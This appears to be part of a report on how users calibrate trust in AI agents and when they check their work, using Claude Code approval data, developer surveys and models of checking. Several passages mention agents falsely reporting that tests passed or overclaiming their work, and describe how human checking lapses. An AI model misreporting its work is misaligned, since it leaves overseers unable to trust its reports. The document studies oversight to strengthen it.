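Discounting a system's stated confidence can also waste information about individual answers. Suppose the new system gives 90 of 100 answers with 99% confidence and the other ten with 79%, and both figures are accurate. If an error would cost 100, only the ten doubtful answers are worth checking. A user who subtracts 20 points from every figure checks all 100, and the 90 needless checks cost her 108 more than they save. If she ignored the figures altogether, she would not know which ten answers to check first.

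Experiments support parts of this account. People in Li and Steyvers's dot task learned to correct for an overconfident AI, and players in the betting game stayed cautious after the AI made confident errors. Each experiment used only one AI, so neither tested whether people would apply the same correction to a new one.

Researchers could test this by training people on an overconfident AI and then replacing it with one whose confidence is accurate. If they told only half of the participants about the replacement, they could also see whether telling people is enough to make them stop discounting the AI's confidence.

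Users may discount agents' reports in the same way. A programmer who has caught an agent falsely reporting that all tests passed may ignore a later agent's admission that it left three files unread, even though the admission identifies files she should check. Or she may find the admission more credible than a claim of success, because it makes the agent's work look worse. The experiments on stated confidence cannot show which reaction is more common.

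### Checking that lapses after a long run of success

People can also become less cautious too soon. In the complacency experiments of the 1990s, people with other tasks to do tended to miss the failures of automation that usually worked.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A system that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of producing 50 outputs without an error. When an error would cost 1,000, users should keep checking until the system's reliability passes 99.75%. To be 95% confident of that, a user whose checks catch 80% of errors would have to check about 1,500 outputs without finding a mistake, and few people would check that many before relaxing.

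The most direct evidence on AI agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command. This alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic contrasts this figure with the 39% of proposed plans that users rejected, but they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they found a mistake.

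In a more informative controlled test, the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Some of the decline may have occurred because people who approve everything quickly get through more requests and so were more likely to reach 50. Anthropic also published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise how poorly people perform.

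If real users are nearly as inattentive, the number of checks they make is a poor measure of their vigilance. When an agent is 98% reliable and a user has a 5% chance of catching an error that would do 100 units of damage, reviewing a command before approving it prevents 0.1 units of damage on average. That may justify a glance, but it is far less protection than a company has in mind when it says that a person approves every action.

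Many users turn off some or all of an agent's requests for permission. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. Users may do this because they trust the agent or because the interruptions annoy them.

These figures do not separate people who had caught an earlier model overclaiming from people who had not. They support the idea that checking lapses, but not the idea that catching an earlier overclaim prevents or delays the lapse.

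### How users of coding agents change with experience

Experienced users still supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions in advance | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

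Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. Newcomers approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible way to supervise an agent whose individual actions are mostly harmless.

Users do not always interrupt an agent to check its work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing context or a correction in 32%, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others interrupted because they already had what they needed. The study did not measure how many of the agent's errors experienced and less experienced users caught, so experienced users could be interrupting more often and still missing more errors.

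The experienced users were also unusual. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People the agent disappointed early on probably did not get that far, so some of the apparent growth in trust may come from distrustful users leaving.

In October 2025, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work, or turns, lasted at least 25 minutes or so. By January 2026, they lasted over 45 minutes. The growth was smooth, without a jump when a new model came out. This is weak evidence that people carry their habits over from one model to the next, because a better model should have produced a visible change if users judged each one afresh. But the number of users was also growing fast, and the median turn remained short, at about 45 seconds.

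Anthropic concludes that people give its models less freedom than the models could handle. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, but notes that task difficulty and running time are not directly comparable. The estimate is also for tasks on which the model succeeds only half the time. At that reliability, checking is worthwhile unless an error would do little harm compared with the effort of checking, so users who supervise such work closely are not showing excessive distrust.

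People supervised agents less often on complex tasks, where errors are probably more likely. Humans had some involvement in 87% of the actions that other companies' agents took through Anthropic's models on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones. This may be because approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds, and because more experienced customers attempt the harder tasks.

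Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses help users only if the agent recognises its own uncertainty, which agents that overclaim often misjudge.

One personal account spans several generations of models. In a conversation Willison published, an Anthropic employee remembered reading every permission request "extremely carefully" when Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and often refusing. She delegated more with each new model. Her early vigilance did not last, but as an Anthropic employee she may have known more about the improvements than most users do.

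None of these measurements follows the same people from a model that overclaimed to a successor that did not. Anthropic can link a user's sessions over time, so it could match users who caught an older model in a false report with similar users who did not, then plant the same harmless test errors in both groups' work with the new model. If past overclaims make people more vigilant, the first group should catch more of the planted errors.

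### Developers' trust and use since 2023

Surveys cover more products and years, though not the same people each year. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asks tens of thousands of developers about AI every year. The figures below come from its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), and from an announcement by its owner, Prosus (2024).

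| | Use AI tools | Trust the accuracy of their output | View AI tools favourably |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 42% | 77% |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 72% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 60% |

Trust fell by ten points in a year while use rose by 17. The share who distrusted the output rose from 31% to 46%. Stack Overflow later said that a neutral option introduced in 2025 complicated the comparison, but 26.6% of the 2024 respondents had already answered that they neither trusted nor distrusted AI's accuracy.

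The models were improving at the time, so the fall in trust could be distrust that ignores progress. It could equally be better calibration, as people who had expected too much learned what the tools get wrong. In 2025, 66% of developers complained of answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI's code took more time. Such errors take a lot of effort to check for and are easy to miss. Developers may also have begun to use AI for harder work, where it fails more often. We can't tell from their answers whether exaggerated claims about AI had led to their disappointment.

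Other surveys do not show the same decline. DORA, a Google research programme on software teams, found that 24% of respondents in 2024 trusted AI-generated code "a lot" or "a great deal", and Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports the same share a year later. TechTarget (2025) reported that the share who trusted AI little or not at all fell from 39.2% to 30%. The surveys reached different people and worded the question differently, so whether developers as a whole lost trust in 2025 is uncertain.

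Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reported that over 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% the year before, but the two figures are hard to compare because the company had changed the possible answers. The most popular answer, at 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which a developer who somewhat distrusted AI in 2025 could also have chosen. Only 6.6% trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions. The share with a favourable view of AI tools, a more comparable measure, rose by just two points to 62%.

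Developers' habits fit the checking rule fairly well. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew, where errors are relatively easy to spot. Only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake can affect customers immediately. This restraint may reflect good judgement about the stakes rather than distrust left over from worse models.

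People who use AI more often also seem less hindered by distrust. In a smaller survey by Stack Overflow (2026), 47% of weekly users called lack of trust a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Frequent use may build trust, or people who trust AI more may use it more often.

### When checking becomes too expensive

If many users stop checking, developers have less reason to deserve their trust. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) study this in *Trust or Check?* with a mathematical model in which trust means checking less often. Users and developers interact repeatedly, and both groups tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. Developers can offer a safe product, which costs more to make, or an unsafe one, for which they may be penalized.

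In one set of simulations, a developer earns 4 in each of ten rounds if a customer uses its product. Safety costs 0.5 per round, and the penalty for an unsafe product is only 0.1. If customers never check, the unsafe product earns 3.9 per round and the safe one 3.5. If customers check every round and leave after the first bad result, the unsafe product earns money only once, an average of 0.39 per round, while the safe one still earns 3.5. Checking therefore makes safety more profitable, which also protects customers who don't check.

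Users can achieve this without checking every round. In one strategy in the model, they check until the product has been safe for three rounds, then check a quarter of the time. If the product is safe, they check an average of 4.75 out of ten rounds.

The outcome then depends on how much each check reduces a user's payoff. When the reduction is small, all developers soon offer safe products. When it is 0.5, an eighth of the benefit that a user gets from a safe product, the simulation cycles. Safe products lead users to stop checking, developers then cut corners, and users start checking again. When the reduction is 1, most users at first accept everything unchecked, developers exploit them, and people eventually abandon the technology.

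When checks were easy, the most common type of user stopped using a product after one bad result but kept checking it. After three bad results in a row, these users checked only occasionally, and they returned if the product had become safe. People who gave up on an oversold system could likewise keep checking it by testing each new version on a few old tasks.

Bashir and colleagues also found that a situation in which products are safe and everyone uses them without checking is stable if the penalty for an unsafe product exceeds the cost of safety. Regulators could therefore reduce the need for customers to be vigilant.

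The model contains no data on how people behave, and its checks never miss a problem. Each developer also offers a customer only one kind of product, so none behaves well for three rounds and then cheats once the customer has relaxed. Users don't carry distrust from one product to the next. An oversold product resembles the unsafe one in that its maker saves money at the user's expense, but it is a guess whether users would react the same way.

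### Checking by stakes and by sample

Some remedies aim to make checking independent of how people feel about a system. A company could use the rule to calculate which outputs are always worth checking, then review a random sample of the rest.

Randomly checking a small share of outputs can reveal a drop in a system's reliability with little waste. If an error would mean a loss of 100, checking the output of a 98% reliable system has a net loss of 0.4 per check, so checking 5% of outputs loses an average of 0.02 per output. Suppose an update then lowers the system's reliability to 90%. Among 1,000 outputs, 50 random checks would now find about four errors instead of one. If reliability were still 98%, they would find four or more less than one time in 100, so the company would have good reason to investigate. Users who had stopped checking after a long run of success might not notice the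 drop for months.

Reviewing only high-stakes actions could also reduce fatigue. In Anthropic's sample of agent actions, only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Reviewing only those would mean about eight requests per 1,000 actions, far fewer than the 50 after which the testers caught almost nothing. However, a model made these classifications, and any irreversible action misclassified as reversible would go through without review.

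Sampling works only if the reviewers pay attention. Companies could adapt Anthropic's test to measure this by planting harmless errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 16 of 20, d is about 0.8. If they catch only three, the company should probably change how it reviews before it adds more reviews.

Many companies seem far from such a system. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Only 14% said their organisation had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and 47% said it relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written. An agent that misunderstood a task when writing the code may well misunderstand it again when reviewing it. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if companies worry about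 this.

### Records, reminders and reliability floors

A measured accuracy record for each version would give users better evidence than their memory of the last one. It could reduce the effect of both lingering distrust and exaggerated claims, because people could look up how often the current version was right. The experiment on speed-dating predictions supports this, since one screen showing the model's actual score removed most of the effect of its stated accuracy.

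A system's accuracy record should come from the buyer's own kind of work, because even a correct score on other work can mislead. If 200 outputs are checked and 98% are accurate, the standard error is about one percentage point, small enough to distinguish 98% from 90% but not from 97%. A company that gets a new version of the system every few weeks may never collect enough cases to justify skipping checks on high-stakes work.

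Software could also compare a record of this kind with the user's trust and intervene when they diverge. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates the system's trustworthiness and the user's trust, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and displays a warning when the gap is too large. They ran it in 15 sessions on hiring, financial and legal tasks. The trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the task, and the chatbot did not react more readily when the stakes were higher, although they had designed it to.

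The checking rule helps explain why the gap between a system's actual reliability and a user's estimate of it is a poor guide to when a warning is needed. A user who thinks a 75% reliable system is right 60% of the time is off by 15 points, but if an error would cost 100, the user should check at either reliability. Another user who thinks a 99% reliable system is right 99.9% of the time is off by less than one point, but if an error would cost 1,000, this user will skip checks that would each save 6 after their cost. A warning should therefore depend on whether the mistaken belief leads the user to make the wrong decision about checking.

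Ding and colleagues had planned to respond to excessive trust with explanations, but corrections narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six cases they observed. Six cases are too few to establish whether corrections work better than explanations. An observer also rated how each intervention affected the system's trustworthiness, so the chatbot was not comparing trust with measured accuracy.

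Telling users about a system's limits could help them decide what to check. It helped the drivers in Beggiato's study, although he recommended reminders because people forget limits they have not encountered. That it would also help users of AI agents is still an inference, and the 97% approval rate is a reason for caution, because people may dismiss frequent reminders as automatically as they approve commands. A reminder would be rarer and more useful if it appeared only when a known limit applied, such as when an agent is about to summarise more files than it can read reliably.

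Makers could also wait until a system is good enough before they release it. Rittenberg and Holland's suggestion of about 70% reliability came from a laboratory task, but the right floor depends on what people will use the system for. If an output saves a user 10 and she checks it, using the system is worthwhile as long as:

10 − c − (1 − d) × (1 − p) × L > 0

The last term is the average loss from errors she misses when checking, and the formula leaves out any loss from repairing the errors she catches. With the earlier values for c and d, the system must be right more than 60% of the time when an error would cause a loss of 100, and more than 96% of the time when it would cause a loss of 1,000. A maker could therefore release a 70% reliable system for low-stakes work while blocking or discouraging riskier uses.

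A reliability floor would spare users some early disappointments, but it could also make them complacent sooner. About half of the people who start with a 98% reliable system would see no errors in their first 34 outputs, and unless the maker tells them about the 2% error rate, they may conclude that they don't need to check.
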